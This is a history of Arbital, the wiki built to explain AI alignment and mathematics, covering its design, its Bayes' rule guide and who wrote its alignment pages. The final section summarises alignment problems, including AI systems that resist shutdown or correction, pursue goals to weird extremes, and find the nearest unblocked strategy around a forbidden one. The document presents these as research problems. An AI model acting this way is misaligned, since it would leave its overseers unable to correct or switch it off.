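# Arbital: the wiki built to explain AI alignment, 2015 to the present

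## What Arbital was and what it was meant to fix

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult ideas. Alexei Andreev, a programmer, began building it in January 2015 from a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and AI researcher. They wanted it to do for explanations what Wikipedia had done for facts, but it stayed small. Volunteers wrote pages on mathematics, and Yudkowsky wrote a well-liked guide to a theorem in probability. He and a few others also wrote pages on AI alignment, which became the largest body of writing on the site. Development stopped in 2017, and the site decayed until February 2025, when the team behind the online forum LessWrong moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong.

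A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. The software keeps every earlier version, so anyone can undo a bad change. Thousands of people may edit a page on a popular subject. According to the Computer History Museum, 14,507 people made about 46,000 edits to Wikipedia's article on George W. Bush. Wikipedia keeps order among its editors partly by forbidding original research, which means they may only summarize what somebody has already published.

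AI alignment is the problem of building advanced AI systems that pursue what their makers intend. In one of Arbital's examples of the difficulty, you ask a very capable machine to paint one car pink. You want it to paint one car and stop, but a machine that pushes every goal as far as it will go might keep painting cars forever. Arbital's term for the desired behavior is "mild optimization", and nobody knew how to produce it.

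Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. By 2015, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to a history of the site on the Effective Altruism Forum. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong in late 2017, as Arbital was winding down. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on alignment and employed him while he designed Arbital. MIRI's researchers were among the first to get access to Arbital.

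### Why Wikipedia was not enough

In *Solving online explanations*, an undated Arbital essay that ends with an appeal to investors, Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent his life since he was fifteen trying to explain complicated subjects, first in long essays and later in sequences of linked blog posts. He thought he had failed more often than he had succeeded, and he partly blamed the tools.

His example of what the existing tools do well is the population of Melbourne. Wikipedia has the number, and the same number will do for every reader. Bayes' rule is harder. The rule tells you how far to change your confidence in a claim when new evidence comes in, and its standard form fits on one line:

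P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(H|E) is the probability of H once you know E. A mathematician needs little more than that, but a schoolchild needs a worked example. Suppose 100 of your last 1,000 emails were spam, and the word "prize" appeared in 80 of the spam emails and 90 of the 900 others. Then 170 emails contained the word and 80 of those were spam, so an email containing "prize" has about a 47 percent chance of being spam. This is the same rule, but a mathematician would find a whole page in this style tedious. Yudkowsky added a third reader, the computer programmer, whose ideal explanation would lose even a high school student who is good at math, so no single page can suit all three.

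Yudkowsky objected that the obvious fix, writing three pages for different readers, would help only readers who could find them. People find a Wikipedia article by searching for the obvious name of its subject. This works because there are few articles for each name, and Wikipedia's editors keep it that way by deleting articles on subjects they don't consider notable. If every article had versions for different readers, the site would be much harder to navigate.

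Wikipedia's editors had already written separate, easier articles on some hard topics. Arbital's *learning from Wikipedia*, a page on the differences between the two sites, mentions *Introduction to general relativity*, which exists because the main article is too hard for most people. The company claimed there that this approach does not scale well. It gave no figures for how often editors had tried it or whether it had helped readers, so the claim rests on Yudkowsky's argument about search. That argument seems sound to me as far as it goes, though a prominent link at the top of a hard article solves a fair amount of the problem.

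Yudkowsky wrote that good explanations were scattered around the internet. Someone who wanted an introduction to Bayes' rule had to search for one that suited them, and when they met an unfamiliar word, they had to click on it without knowing what they would find, then start searching again. The only systematic solution he could find was a university degree, where each course and textbook assumes the earlier ones. Arbital was meant to put every version of an explanation at one address. A reader puzzled by a term could hover over it for a summary, switch to a less technical tab if the page was still too hard, and, as a last resort, press a button for a reading list that led from what they already knew to the new idea.

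The company had other complaints about Wikipedia, and these matter more for the alignment pages. The rule against original research keeps out the part of science that scientists care about most. The notability test drives specialists away to their own wikis, as it did *World of Warcraft* players. When two editors fight over an article, the administrator who steps in is usually fair-minded but may know little about the subject. Much of what Yudkowsky wanted to explain about alignment was his own recent work, under names he had made up, and Wikipedia's rules would have allowed little of it.

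Those rules do help strangers settle disputes, however. An editor who doubts a figure for Melbourne can check it against the published source. But if an editor finds a paragraph on Bayes' rule confusing and its writer disagrees, each has only an opinion. Arbital planned to replace the rules with a system of earned standing, in which proven experts would settle disputes in their own fields. Appointed reviewers would check the mathematics until the system was ready. It did not exist when Yudkowsky wrote his appeal to investors, so only people with an invitation could edit or comment.

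Andreev's *Arbital* (2015), a description of the site that he revised until August 2016, sorts the site's competitors into two groups. Wikipedia and MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, are open to contributors but hard to learn from. Khan Academy and Better Explained teach well, but outsiders cannot add to them. Arbital was meant to be open and also to teach. The gap between the two groups could be an opportunity, or a sign that open sites have trouble producing good teaching. Andreev had seen some evidence for the second reading. When Yudkowsky first pitched the idea to him in 2014, he looked for earlier projects to organize knowledge in a similar way, found a great many, and concluded that practically all of them were dead. He turned Yudkowsky down, but changed his mind some months later.

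### The plan in five parts

By his own account Andreev needed until the summer of 2015 to grasp the whole of what Yudkowsky had in mind. It came to five problems, which they meant to tackle roughly in this order, with some overlap:

1. Explanations: a better Wikipedia, with a page for each concept and an order of reading to suit each reader.
2. Debate: blogs and comments on the same site, with the discussion of a question in one place and of high quality.
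3. Notifications: news for readers about replies and new articles, and for writers about comments on their pages and proposed changes.
4. Rating: a way to tell which pages and comments are good that people cannot easily game. Andreev thought that a good enough solution might replace Yelp, the site for reviews of restaurants and shops.
5. Karma: a rating for each user, with rules for what a given rating allows and for how far a good name in mathematics should count in a discussion of art.

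Yudkowsky had the largest hopes for the second part. He wanted a world where "an argument only needs to happen once", as he wrote in his earlier essay and again in *Eliezer's vision for Arbital*, which repeated most of that essay but asked for helpers instead of investors. Arbital would record all the branches of a dispute in one place, with some indication of who believed what, and people would check it for the state of a debate as they now check Wikipedia for the population of a city. He admitted that this was considerably harder than explaining things and that the site had none of the necessary parts yet. A single page explaining Bayes' rule would be a first step, since people who keep having the same argument often lack the same explanation.

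People stop arguing over Melbourne's population because they accept the census, but an orderly record of who believes what about the dangers of AI gives them nothing comparable to accept. Arbital let readers "like" a page early on, but the plan left the fuller reputation system, which might have rewarded writers for their work, until last. Yudkowsky later maintained that his full design would have given people reasons to write, and that the project ran out of time before anyone built those features.

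*Now I am become Life, the protector of worlds* (2015) announced Arbital's first working version at the end of 2015, which the company estimated had about 20 percent of its intended features. The first subject was alignment, then called "value alignment theory", and the first users were mostly researchers at MIRI and at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The team planned to take up another subject, probably effective altruism, once the alignment pages were good and the area was "sustainably growing". Within about four months, the team had made mathematics its main subject instead, and few people besides Yudkowsky were using the site seriously.

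### The people

Yudkowsky designed Arbital and wrote more of its content than almost anyone else. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team's announcement of the move, estimates that he wrote about a quarter of a million words, most of them on alignment. Andreev wrote all the code until about April 2016, when Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined him. Eric Bruylant, who had experience with Wikipedia's community, worked part time on Arbital's community, running its chat channel and writing guidelines for contributors. By the end of 2016 the company was presenting Arbital as a home for debate. Its post *Arbital as single conversational locus* (2016) described it that way and listed Andreev, Rogstad, Zolayvar and Bruylant as the team, with Yudkowsky as an adviser.

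Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who is now MIRI's president, wrote a guide to logarithms and pages on abstract algebra for Arbital. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he is the main author of most of the institute's research agenda on the theory of reliable agents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with his own approach, has debated alignment with Yudkowsky at length. Arbital's index lists him as the author of pages such as *Modeling AI control with humans*.

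### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2014 | Yudkowsky pitches the idea to Andreev, who declines |
| January 2015 | Andreev and Yudkowsky start work |
| End of 2015 | First version opens to alignment researchers |
| About April 2016 | Rogstad and Zolayvar join; mathematics becomes the main subject |
| August 2016 | The company raises money from investors |
| December 2016 | The company promotes Arbital as a place for debate |
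| Early 2017 | Rogstad and Zolayvar leave; Andreev starts on Arbital 2.0 |
| End of 2017 | Andreev gives up Arbital 2.0 |
| 30 January 2018 | Andreev publishes a postmortem |
| February 2025 | LessWrong's team imports the public pages |

Most of the dates before 2018 come from *Arbital postmortem* (2018), which Andreev wrote from memory. Andreev warned that some of them were fuzzy.

Most of what Arbital published consists of concept pages, which explain one idea where an encyclopedia would list facts about a subject. A wiki of such pages is self-sustaining if it keeps gaining new and revised ones without its founders having to write or commission them. Wikipedia became self-sustaining long ago, but Arbital never did, although its authors knew their subjects and some of them wrote very well. In his 2017 public notice, *What's up with Arbital?*, Andreev said of the mathematics pages that the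 team could not find enough people who would spend the time to write good explanations. That is surely true, but it doesn't explain why so few people would, when so many had done something similar for Wikipedia.

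## The guide to Bayes' rule and the software that chose pages for each reader

A writer on Arbital had to record what a reader should know before opening a page and what the reader would know after finishing it. The software used these records to choose pages for each reader. Its fullest test was the guide to Bayes' rule, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 with help from Soares. Many people loved the guide, but the company never found out how much of that was due to the software.

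### Pages, greenlinks and lenses

In *Arbital features*, Andreev (2015) described the page as the site's basic building block. A page could have parents and children. For example, the pages on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division were children of the page on arithmetic. Tags linked pages on related subjects more loosely.

Arbital called a link with a pop-up summary a greenlink. If the linked page had versions for different readers, the reader could choose the summary that suited them. Greenlinks also let writers use a term such as conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true, without defining it again. Arbital's guide for authors recommended this when most readers would already know the term and the rest could quickly pick up the gist.

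Readers who needed more than a summary could turn to a concept page's other tabs, which Arbital called lenses. In Andreev's example, the main tab on derivatives would use limits and a lot of notation, while a lens would use tangent lines and pictures. Arbital's page on lenses told writers to aim the main tab at whoever was most likely to open it, which meant jargon for partially ordered sets and plain words for addition. But according to the guide for authors, the main tab was always the most technical one.

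Lenses were for different readers, so someone who disagreed with a page on the causes of global warming was supposed to write a separate page. But someone who thought a page was too badly written to fix could write a new lens beside it, and if readers preferred the new lens, it could become the main tab. This is a sensible way to settle disputes about clarity, which editors can't resolve by citing a source. However, it requires two people willing to write the same page, and Arbital often had trouble finding even one.

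### Requisites and paths

To choose pages for a reader, the software tracked what the reader knew using requisites, and any page could serve as one. According to Arbital's documentation, each requisite was in one of three states for each reader: "not known", "known" or "wanted". Each started as "not known". Readers could declare at the bottom of a page that they understood it, and Arbital accepted this without checking. They also acquired a requisite by working through a page that taught it. The "wanted" state usually came from a questionnaire.

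(Arbital's own term "mark" meant something else. A reader could highlight a passage and mark it as confusing, as containing a typo, or as raising a question. By default only that reader and the page's authors saw the mark. One remedy that Arbital suggested to authors for a confusing passage was to add a requirement to the page.)

Writers connected pages to requisites with two relations, "requires" and "teaches". A page on integrals would require derivatives. Several pages could teach the same thing to different people, as in Arbital's example that "JavaScript for beginners" and "From Java to JavaScript" might both teach JavaScript functions. Writers were not supposed to mark a page on Bitcoin as teaching the blockchain if it only mentioned it. They were also not supposed to require every concept that a proof used, since the point was to describe the shortest route for a learner.

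When a reader asked to learn a concept, the software built a path. Arbital's documentation gives the procedure:

1. List the requisites the reader wants to learn.
2. Remove those the reader already knows.
3. For each one left, find a page that teaches it and add that page to the path.
4. Take the requirements of those pages and go back to step 2.
5. Put the pages in order, so that each requisite comes before the pages that require it.

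If two pages required each other, the software broke the circle arbitrarily. If several pages taught the same requisite, it chose one using what the documentation calls a "somewhat complex scoring function", which ranked pages with fewer requirements higher, other things being equal. Readers could view the result as a sequence or a tree, and the tree also let them explore the alternatives.

InterBook, an earlier system for online textbooks, colored its links to show whether a reader was ready for the page behind them, and it had a "teach me" button that listed the pages a reader needed first. But a textbook has a limited scope, and somebody is responsible for the whole of it. Arbital was supposed to work on any subject, with many authors building up a network of requisites piece by piece. According to Arbital's description of its larger plans, each author could use the connections the others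 had made, and nobody would need to write code for a particular page. But the network had to be built before the software could use it. If a writer marked a page as requiring algebra, the software could not send readers to learn algebra until somebody had written a page about it.

### Two readers, one concept

Here is an illustration. The steps are Arbital's own, but the four pages and their requisites are made up.

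| Page | Requires | Teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios | Nothing | Ratios |
| Letters for numbers | Ratios | Algebra |
| The formula for conditional probability | Algebra | Conditional probability |
| Bayes' rule in odds | Ratios, conditional probability | Bayes' rule |

Two readers ask to learn Bayes' rule. One has told the site that she knows ratios and algebra, and the other has told it nothing. Neither knows Bayes' rule, so the software adds the page "Bayes' rule in odds" to both paths, then checks that page's prerequisites.

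For the reader with algebra, the software crosses out ratios, which she already knows, and adds the page "The formula for conditional probability". That page requires algebra, which she also knows, so the search ends with a path of two pages.

For a reader who doesn't know algebra, the software removes nothing from the list. It adds the pages on ratios and conditional probability. The conditional probability page requires algebra, so the software also adds "Letters for numbers", which requires only ratios, already on the list. The reader's path is then ratios, "Letters for numbers", conditional probability, and Bayes' rule.

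So far the system does what Yudkowsky wanted. If somebody then wrote a fifth page that taught conditional probability slowly with pictures and required nothing, the reader without algebra would be better off, since he could skip "Letters for numbers". The other reader would probably prefer the formula, but the documented preference for pages with fewer requirements would give her the pictures, unless the scoring function used a more sophisticated rule that the documentation leaves out. Authors who complained that the software had picked somebody else's page learned that this was "technically a feature", because two pages that teach the same requisite should be interchangeable. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that different pages suit different people.

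The documented procedure was good at leaving out what a reader already knew, but it did much less to adjust to how fast the reader wanted to go. Arbital relied on people for that. Its documentation index includes tags for low-speed and high-speed explanations, and readers of the Bayes guide could switch between pages with two buttons, "Say what?" and "Go faster".

### How the guide sorted its readers

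The authors' guide describes a version of the Bayes guide that sorted readers mostly by how much mathematics they knew, from Math 0 to Math 3, and asked a few further questions on subjects such as logic and calculus. It warns new authors against copying this too eagerly, since keeping the pattern simple had been "part of the work".

A conversation that somebody pasted into the comments on Arbital's *Bayes' rule* concept page is about an option for people who are "bad at math". Bruylant explained that the option was mainly for people with an aversion to math, whom Arbital could not yet help. A contributor named Joe pointed out that plenty of people call themselves bad at math without disliking it, such as those who can't multiply two-digit numbers but would happily use a calculator. He suggested the wording "I don't like math" instead.

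The surviving version of Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide has one question, "Which case fits you best?", with four answers. Each answer marks two requisites as wanted or not wanted, one for the different forms of the rule and one for its implications. The combination determines the reader's route through the guide.

| Reader's answer | Different forms | Implications | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding of theory and practice | Not wanted | Not wanted | 3 pages |
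| Reads algebra easily and wants the basics fast | Wanted | Not wanted | 1 page |
| The basics, and why people think the rule matters | Not wanted | Wanted | 8 pages |
| Everything | Wanted | Wanted | 12 pages |

Only one of these answers is about what the reader already knows, and the others are about how much the reader wants to read. In *Creating a /learn/ link*, Andreev (2016) had described how a reader who answered the guide's questions would go to a page with a path that the software had just generated. In the surviving version, the authors typed out the list of pages for each route themselves, and the software shows the list that matches the reader's answer. The company's best example of automatic paths seems to have ended up, for practical purposes, as a menu of handmade reading lists, which a blog could offer with four links.

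Unlike links, the software let writers make a sentence depend on which pages the reader had already seen and which were still to come. On Arbital's *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds*, people who have read the guide's opening page learn that the new puzzle has the same structure as the one they just solved, and everyone else gets that earlier puzzle from scratch. Yudkowsky's (2016) *Introduction to Bayes' rule* ended with congratulations and a suggestion to take a break, shown only to readers with more pages ahead of them.

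This made the pages smoother to read but harder to edit. Tom Voltz, a reader, proposed an edit to clarify a point of notation on Yudkowsky's page, then reported that he seemed to have broken the display, because parts of the script behind the page had started to show.

### The nurse's problem

*Frequency diagrams* (Soares, 2016), the opening page of all three longer routes, casts the reader as a nurse screening students for a disease called Diseasitis. The nurse expects 20 percent of the students to have it. The test is a tongue depressor that turns black for 90 percent of sick students and 30 percent of healthy ones. The reader is asked how likely a student is to be sick if the depressor turns black.

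Out of 100 students, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy. A tongue depressor turns black for 18 of the sick students and 24 of the healthy ones. So 18 of the 42 students with black depressors are sick, which is 3/7, or about 43 percent.

The same answer comes out faster in odds. There is 1 sick student for every 4 healthy ones, so the odds before the test are 1 : 4. A sick student is three times as likely as a healthy one to turn the depressor black, since 90 : 30 is the same as 3 : 1. Multiply the two:

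(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (3 : 4)

Among students with black depressors, 3 are sick for every 4 who are healthy, which is again 3 out of 7. The same method works for the earlier spam example, where 1 email in 10 was spam, so the odds were 1 : 9. The word "prize" was eight times as common in spam as in other email, and (1 : 9) × (8 : 1) gives 8 : 9. An email containing the word therefore has an 8 in 17 chance of being spam, or about 47 percent.

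The guide's second page uses a picture of a waterfall to explain why the nurse can ignore the actual numbers of students. A red stream and a blue stream flow over the top, some of each drains away to the side, and the rest mixes in a pool at the bottom. The pool's color stays the same if both streams double, or if half as much of each reaches the pool. Only the ratios matter, so a positive result from a test that catches 60 percent of sick people and wrongly flags 20 percent of healthy ones is exactly as strong evidence as a positive result from the nurse's test.

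According to Arbital's entry for the Diseasitis problem, every path in the guide uses it, including the one-page route, so comparing the paths shows what the sorting changed. The slow route has three pages on Diseasitis, with a proof on the third. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives the odds calculation almost at once, followed by a proof and a problem about a bathtub full of coins. Half of the coins are fair, a third land heads 25 percent of the time, and a sixth land heads 75 percent of the time. The problem is to find how likely a coin drawn from the tub is to be fair if three flips give heads, tails, heads.

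With three kinds of coin, the starting odds are (3 : 2 : 1). Heads multiplies them by (2 : 1 : 3) and tails by (2 : 3 : 1). After the three flips the odds are (24 : 6 : 9), so the probability that the coin is fair is 8/13, or about 62 percent. Readers on the slow side of the guide learn this method of combining several pieces of evidence only if they choose the twelve-page route.

Readers' comments show where the explanations failed them. Dewi Morgan wanted the page on odds to explain what odds are. Another reader asked for ten practice problems at each level instead of one or two. Yudkowsky had joked that the upright bar in P(X|Y) is "helpfully symmetrical", so that it gives you no clue about which side holds the assumption. A third reader took the joke seriously and wondered what they were missing.

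A reader caught an error in the concept page's harder puzzle, about a cancer that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is 99 percent accurate. The reader calculated that a person who tests positive has a 1 in 102 chance of having the cancer, saw that the page gave about 1 in 101, and asked, "Where did I go wrong?" The reader's answer was correct. Out of a million people, 99 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do 9,999 of the rest. The *odds* are therefore 1 : 101, but the *probability* is 99 out of 10,098, or 1 in 102. The page now gives the right answer, and a note contains the arithmetic and a request not to change it back.

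### Was it the software or the writing?

Yudkowsky wrote the guide to show what Arbital could do. Andreev recalled that the team revised it several times over a few months, adjusting the features and getting more readers to keep going. Meanwhile they worked on the requisites. Yudkowsky was never satisfied with these, the special cases piled up, and the programmers were trying to make about 30 pages work together in just the right way. Andreev later thought they should have stopped sooner. With more pages and more writers, he wrote, many of the team's internal arguments would have settled themselves.

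The guide was popular. Yudkowsky put a notice at the top of his earlier introduction, *Bayes' Theorem*, telling visitors that the new guide was vastly improved and that they should read it instead. Freethought Blogs' *Back to Basics* (2018), whose writer followed that advice, praises the guide for asking about the reader's experience and adjusting the explanation, for its good diagrams, for explaining the same idea in several ways, and for its good treatment of p-values. Only the adjustment clearly depends on Arbital's software, since a good textbook could have the other three merits.

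Andreev could not tell whether the format had helped or whether people simply liked Yudkowsky's writing. Readers could not tell him either, because a reader on a well-chosen path never sees the worse path they might have had. By Andreev's rough memory, Arbital had between 50 and 200 readers a day at its height, and most of them arrived from Yudkowsky's old introduction to Bayes' rule. They had already gone looking for his explanation, so it's not surprising that they liked another one.

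The limited evidence seems to favor the writing over the software, though Yudkowsky didn't do all of the writing. Soares wrote the page that most readers saw first, which was among the better-liked pages on the site. Yudkowsky was himself cautious about the software, telling potential investors that the guide was "just a demo" and that Arbital still lacked features it needed for explaining things.

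The company needed to know whether the guide had succeeded because of the software or because two gifted explainers had worked hard on it. It was asking other people to write, and they would have to put up with requisites, lenses and conditional sentences. Unless those features made an ordinary good writer's explanations better, they were mostly extra work, and that writer had little reason to choose Arbital over a blog.

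A fairly simple experiment could have separated the two. New visitors who did not come from Yudkowsky's old page would all answer the guide's question, then be randomly assigned either the route that matched their answer or one of the other routes. A week later, everyone would get a fresh problem of the same kind. If readers on mismatched routes solved it just as often, the matching added nothing.

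To measure the author's contribution, the company would have needed a second set of pages, covering the same steps and the same problem, from a competent writer with no special gift for this. Half of the visitors in each group would read those pages instead. There are four possible outcomes of interest:

- Matching helps with both sets of pages. Then the software works, and it works for ordinary writers.
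- Matching helps only with Yudkowsky's and Soares's pages. Then the software is useful, but only to people who hardly need it.
- Matching makes no difference, and their pages beat the others. Then readers were praising the writing.
- Nothing makes any difference. Then people enjoyed the guide without learning more from it.

Arbital's small audience would have limited what the experiment could find. Suppose 100 visitors a day entered it for two months, and one in ten came back to take the test. That leaves about 600 people, 300 with matched routes and 300 without. Groups of this size would reliably reveal a gap of about 11 percentage points in the share who solved the problem, but could easily miss a smaller one. It would be harder still to tell whether matching helped one set of pages more than the other.

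The second set of pages would have been the hard part, since it required the kind of writer Arbital could not find. But the company could have tried the random routes with the pages it already had.

### Soares's guide to logarithms

A logarithm is how many copies of one number you must multiply together to reach another, so the logarithm of 1,000 in base 10 is 3. In his guide, Soares asked what a digit is worth, while most textbooks explain little more than this definition.

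One of his pages begins with a puzzle about storing data with coins, each showing heads or tails, or with wheels, each showing one of ten digits. If a coin costs $1, how much is a wheel worth? Ten coins can show 1,024 different patterns and three wheels can show 1,000, so three wheels are worth slightly less than ten coins, and one wheel is worth less than $3.34. Comparing longer rows of coins and wheels narrows the price to between $3.32 and $3.33. The exact figure is the base-2 logarithm of 10. Other pages in the guide develop the same idea, treating a logarithm as the length of a number and as the change in the cost of sending a message.

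The team hoped that Arbital would slowly gain readers if guides like these two appeared often enough, but such guides were rare. Few people were willing to write them, and Andreev also blamed a shortage of people who could write this well. The format made the work harder because each page had to make sense to people arriving from different places and also fit with the others as a sequence. Andreev thought that writing explanations in separate pieces was very hard even when the pieces didn't have to fit together.

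Arbital advised new authors to choose something they had already explained many times, and to keep the project small and basic enough to finish in less than a year. It advised against starting by listing all the concepts in a field and making a small placeholder page for each, because Yudkowsky had tried this and found that it wasn't much fun. Wikipedia has grown partly through contributions that take a minute, such as adding a date or correcting a name. Writing a guide on Arbital was more like writing a short textbook, and the volunteers who wrote mathematics pages in 2016 had to do this in their spare time.

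## The alignment pages: who wrote them, in what form, and who read them

Only three people have their names on Arbital's alignment pages, compared with more than twenty on its mathematics pages. Yudkowsky's name is on nearly all the alignment pages, and he wrote a quarter of a million words for the site.

### How many pages there are

In *Arbital Scrape V2*, the LessWrong user emmab published a copy of the site as plain web pages, because Arbital had become too slow to use and too hard to search. The copy's indexes list the pages by editor, tag and likes, with one name under each title.

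A count of the titles in Arbital's *By Editor*, Arbital's *By Tag* and the index of likes gives about 95 alignment pages. It includes each title once and leaves out pages on probability, decision theory and Arbital's own features. Four of the pages are under Christiano's name, one is under Soares's, and about 90 are under Yudkowsky's. A few are borderline. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, but it is included because Yudkowsky introduced it as a recipe for an evil superintelligence. The true total is certainly higher, since LessWrong's 2025 reading list has alignment pages that the count missed, such as "Corporations vs. superintelligences".

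*By Tag* has a group of sixteen pages on open problems in alignment, from the shutdown problem to low impact. Fifteen have Yudkowsky's name on them, and the other, "Corrigibility", has Soares's.

Listing one name per title gives only a rough record of who wrote each page. "Advanced agent properties", a page on how smart a machine must be before its goals become dangerous, appears in the lists of at least two editors, so somebody besides Yudkowsky worked on it. But the index does not distinguish between adding a whole section and correcting a comma.

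Mathematics attracted many more writers than alignment, partly because the company recruited mathematics writers in 2016 and did not make the same effort for alignment. There were also far fewer people who could write about alignment. So few worked on it full time that one Arbital page was meant to list them all. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the alignment pages put writers off. The software can't be the whole explanation either, because both subjects used it.

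### One branch of the tree

Each page had a teaser, which Arbital called its clickbait. The teaser for the page about clickbait was "The text you are reading right now is clickbait." The teaser for "Corrigibility" was "I can't let you do that, Dave", after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order. Greenlinks and teasers made it easy to wander from page to page, but the pages were also arranged from broad problems down to narrow ones.

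Here is the branch on corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets you correct it after you tell it that you gave it the wrong values. The indentation follows the pages' short descriptions and may differ in places from the parent and child links that the site recorded.

- **AI alignment**
  - **Corrigibility**
    - **Hard problem of corrigibility**: how to build an agent that reasons as if it were incomplete and needed outside correction
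      - **Utility indifference**: a proposed solution, in which the agent gains nothing by preventing its own shutdown
    - **Shutdown problem**: how to build an AI that lets you switch it off, although this interferes with its goals
    - **Interruptibility**: a version of the problem for machine learning, where the agent must not learn to prevent interruptions
    - **Averting instrumental pressures**: how to stop almost any goal from giving the agent a reason to improve itself and resist shutdown
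      - **Averting self-improvement**: the same question for self-improvement alone
    - **Problem of fully updated deference**: why an AI that is unsure of its goals might still defend its off-switch

This structure works well for readers, because someone who has never thought about off-switches can start at the top and go down as far as their interest lasts. It also shows how much Yudkowsky had decided before anyone else arrived. A newcomer with something to say about off-switches would have had to work out which problem on his list it belonged to, or persuade him to add another.

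Some pages only defined a word. Arbital advised authors to write a glossary page whenever they used an ordinary word in a special sense, and its alignment pages included definitions of "value", "utility", "instrumental" and even "programmer". "Value" meant whatever the speaker hoped intelligent life would achieve in the future, so people with different ethical views could use the same sentence about aligning an AI with value.

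Arbital also marked gaps in its coverage. It labeled pages that gave only a brief overview as "stubs" and asked readers to expand them. A red link pointed to a page that nobody had written yet, and according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, authors typically used one to signal a concept that still needed explaining. Similar invitations helped Wikipedia grow, but a missing page on one of Yudkowsky's concepts was harder to write than one on a river, which could be researched in an atlas, because the writer had to know what Yudkowsky meant by the concept.

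### Christiano's posts

Christiano had written his posts for his own blog on AI control, his name for much the same problem as AI alignment. Arbital kept them together under the title "Paul Christiano's AI control blog", and they appear in the same indexes as Yudkowsky's pages.

Christiano's pages read quite differently, as reports from someone in the middle of a research project to readers who have followed his earlier posts. Arbital's index shows the opening words of pages that had no teaser, and "Modeling AI control with humans" opens with Christiano explaining that he has been trying to build an aligned AI out of modules that each maximize a reward. "Handling errors with arguments" starts from his recent proposal.

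A concept page is supposed to stay useful, and anyone who can improve it should. But Christiano's posts were finished when he published them. Another person could correct a typo but could hardly revise a sentence about what Christiano had been trying to do. Soares had a similar collection, "Nate's ruminations", which reproduced posts from a blog. So part of the wiki consisted of blog posts that no second editor was going to extend.

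One of Arbital's main aims was to record both sides of a disagreement in one place. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about a good deal, but the index lists their work side by side and includes no page that sets out where they disagree. The best recent example Andreev could think of a debate summarized for the public was theirs, which a third researcher, Jessica Taylor, had mediated and written up. He presented it as an exception, since such summaries take a lot of time and few people write them.

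### The usual form of a page

A typical alignment page by Yudkowsky names a problem, defines it and illustrates it with a memorable example. It then answers the objections a clever reader will raise and explains why the remedies that reader will suggest fail. Often an objection or a remedy gets its own page, so the argument continues across several pages.

Yudkowsky defines "edge instantiation," for example, to mean that, for most goals we might write down or teach, the outcome that best meets the goal lies at a weird extreme. His teaser describes an AI that is asked to make people happy and fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy.

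Some invented numbers show why the extreme wins. Suppose the machine has 1,000 metric tons of material and wants as many happy beings as possible. If each being weighs *m*, the number it can make is

N = 1,000 tons / *m*

The machine can make 10,000 people at 100 kilograms each. If the smallest thing that meets its definition of "happy" weighs one gram, it can make a billion of those instead. The number of beings rises as the mass of each one falls, so the machine makes each being as small as the definition permits.

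If you then add a rule that nothing under 50 kilograms counts, the machine will make 20,000 objects of exactly 50 kilograms, each with the minimal contents the definition requires. Yudkowsky calls this "nearest unblocked strategy". When you forbid one bad solution, a machine that is searching hard enough will find the next best one that you didn't think to forbid. The page with the teaser "One does not simply solve the value alignment problem" covers "patch resistance", the tendency of a problem to keep coming back in this way.

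"Missing the weird alternative" explains why someone might overlook such a silly outcome. Yudkowsky argued that people who hear "produce smiles" may never think of tiny molecular smiley faces, because our brains look only for ways of producing smiles that we would like. "Mild optimization" and "Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)" discuss machines that don't maximize at all. Yudkowsky thought that real machines could not truly maximize anything and that settling for "good enough" didn't seem to solve the problem, so he asked for a third option.

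Other pages start from a proposed safety measure. The teaser for "Boxed AI" proposes limiting how an AI can interact with the world and adds, "That'll make it safe, right??" Another page considers a machine that can only tell us whether a theorem has a proof. Yudkowsky thought we might be able to build one safely, but he could not see how to save the world with it.

He dealt with objections to his theories in the same way. The Orthogonality Thesis is the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. Some people object that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than one that wants them only to make paperclips. Yudkowsky wrote a page arguing that the second agent will do almost as well. Another page discussed his habit of predicting difficulties with machines that nobody had built yet, and readers could record whether they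 approved of the habit.

The pages' examples are memorable, and Yudkowsky often anticipates the reader's objections. The weakness is that nearly everything rests on argument. Yudkowsky called edge instantiation a "hypothesized" problem. Nobody had an AI of the kind he was describing, so nobody could test his claims by experiment, and an unconvinced reader could check them only against other arguments.

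### What was left for a second editor

Suppose a researcher reads "Edge instantiation" and thinks Yudkowsky is wrong, because she expects a machine that learns from many human examples to pick up ordinary human ideas of happiness and avoid the extremes. What should she do with the page?

She can't correct the definition, because Yudkowsky coined the term and decides what it means. She could add her point to the objections, but he would be entitled to answer it, and the page would become a debate in which he defines the terms. She could write her own page, as Arbital recommended to people who disagreed, but the original would still have one author. On Wikipedia she could have looked for a published critic and added a sentence citing them, which would have made her one of the page's authors.

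Arbital used the label "guarded definition" when at least one side expected pressure to stretch a term and wanted to prevent it. This was a sensible precaution in a field where people argue past each other, but it also gave newcomers reason to be careful about editing the first paragraph. Another label, "Work in progress", was a request to check with the current editor before making major changes.

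A second writer could use a lens to explain the same idea to different readers, as happened in mathematics. Jason Gross wrote the main page on uncountability, the fact that some infinities are bigger than others, along with two gentler introductions, and Patrick Stevens wrote the formal version for advanced readers. Some alignment pages also have companion pages, but Yudkowsky's name is on all four of the following. "Mindcrime", about the risk that a machine's thoughts might contain unhappy conscious beings, has a separate introduction. "Ontology identification problem", about tying an AI's goals to a picture of the world that keeps changing, has a separate technical tutorial.

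That leaves typos, extra examples and the open problems. The open problems were a sincere request for help, and "Other-izing" had the word "wanted" in its title. But a good answer would have been a research result, and researchers usually publish those under their own names. Andreev came to think that most people would not do the extra work of building detailed models with others, especially if their names were not attached to it.

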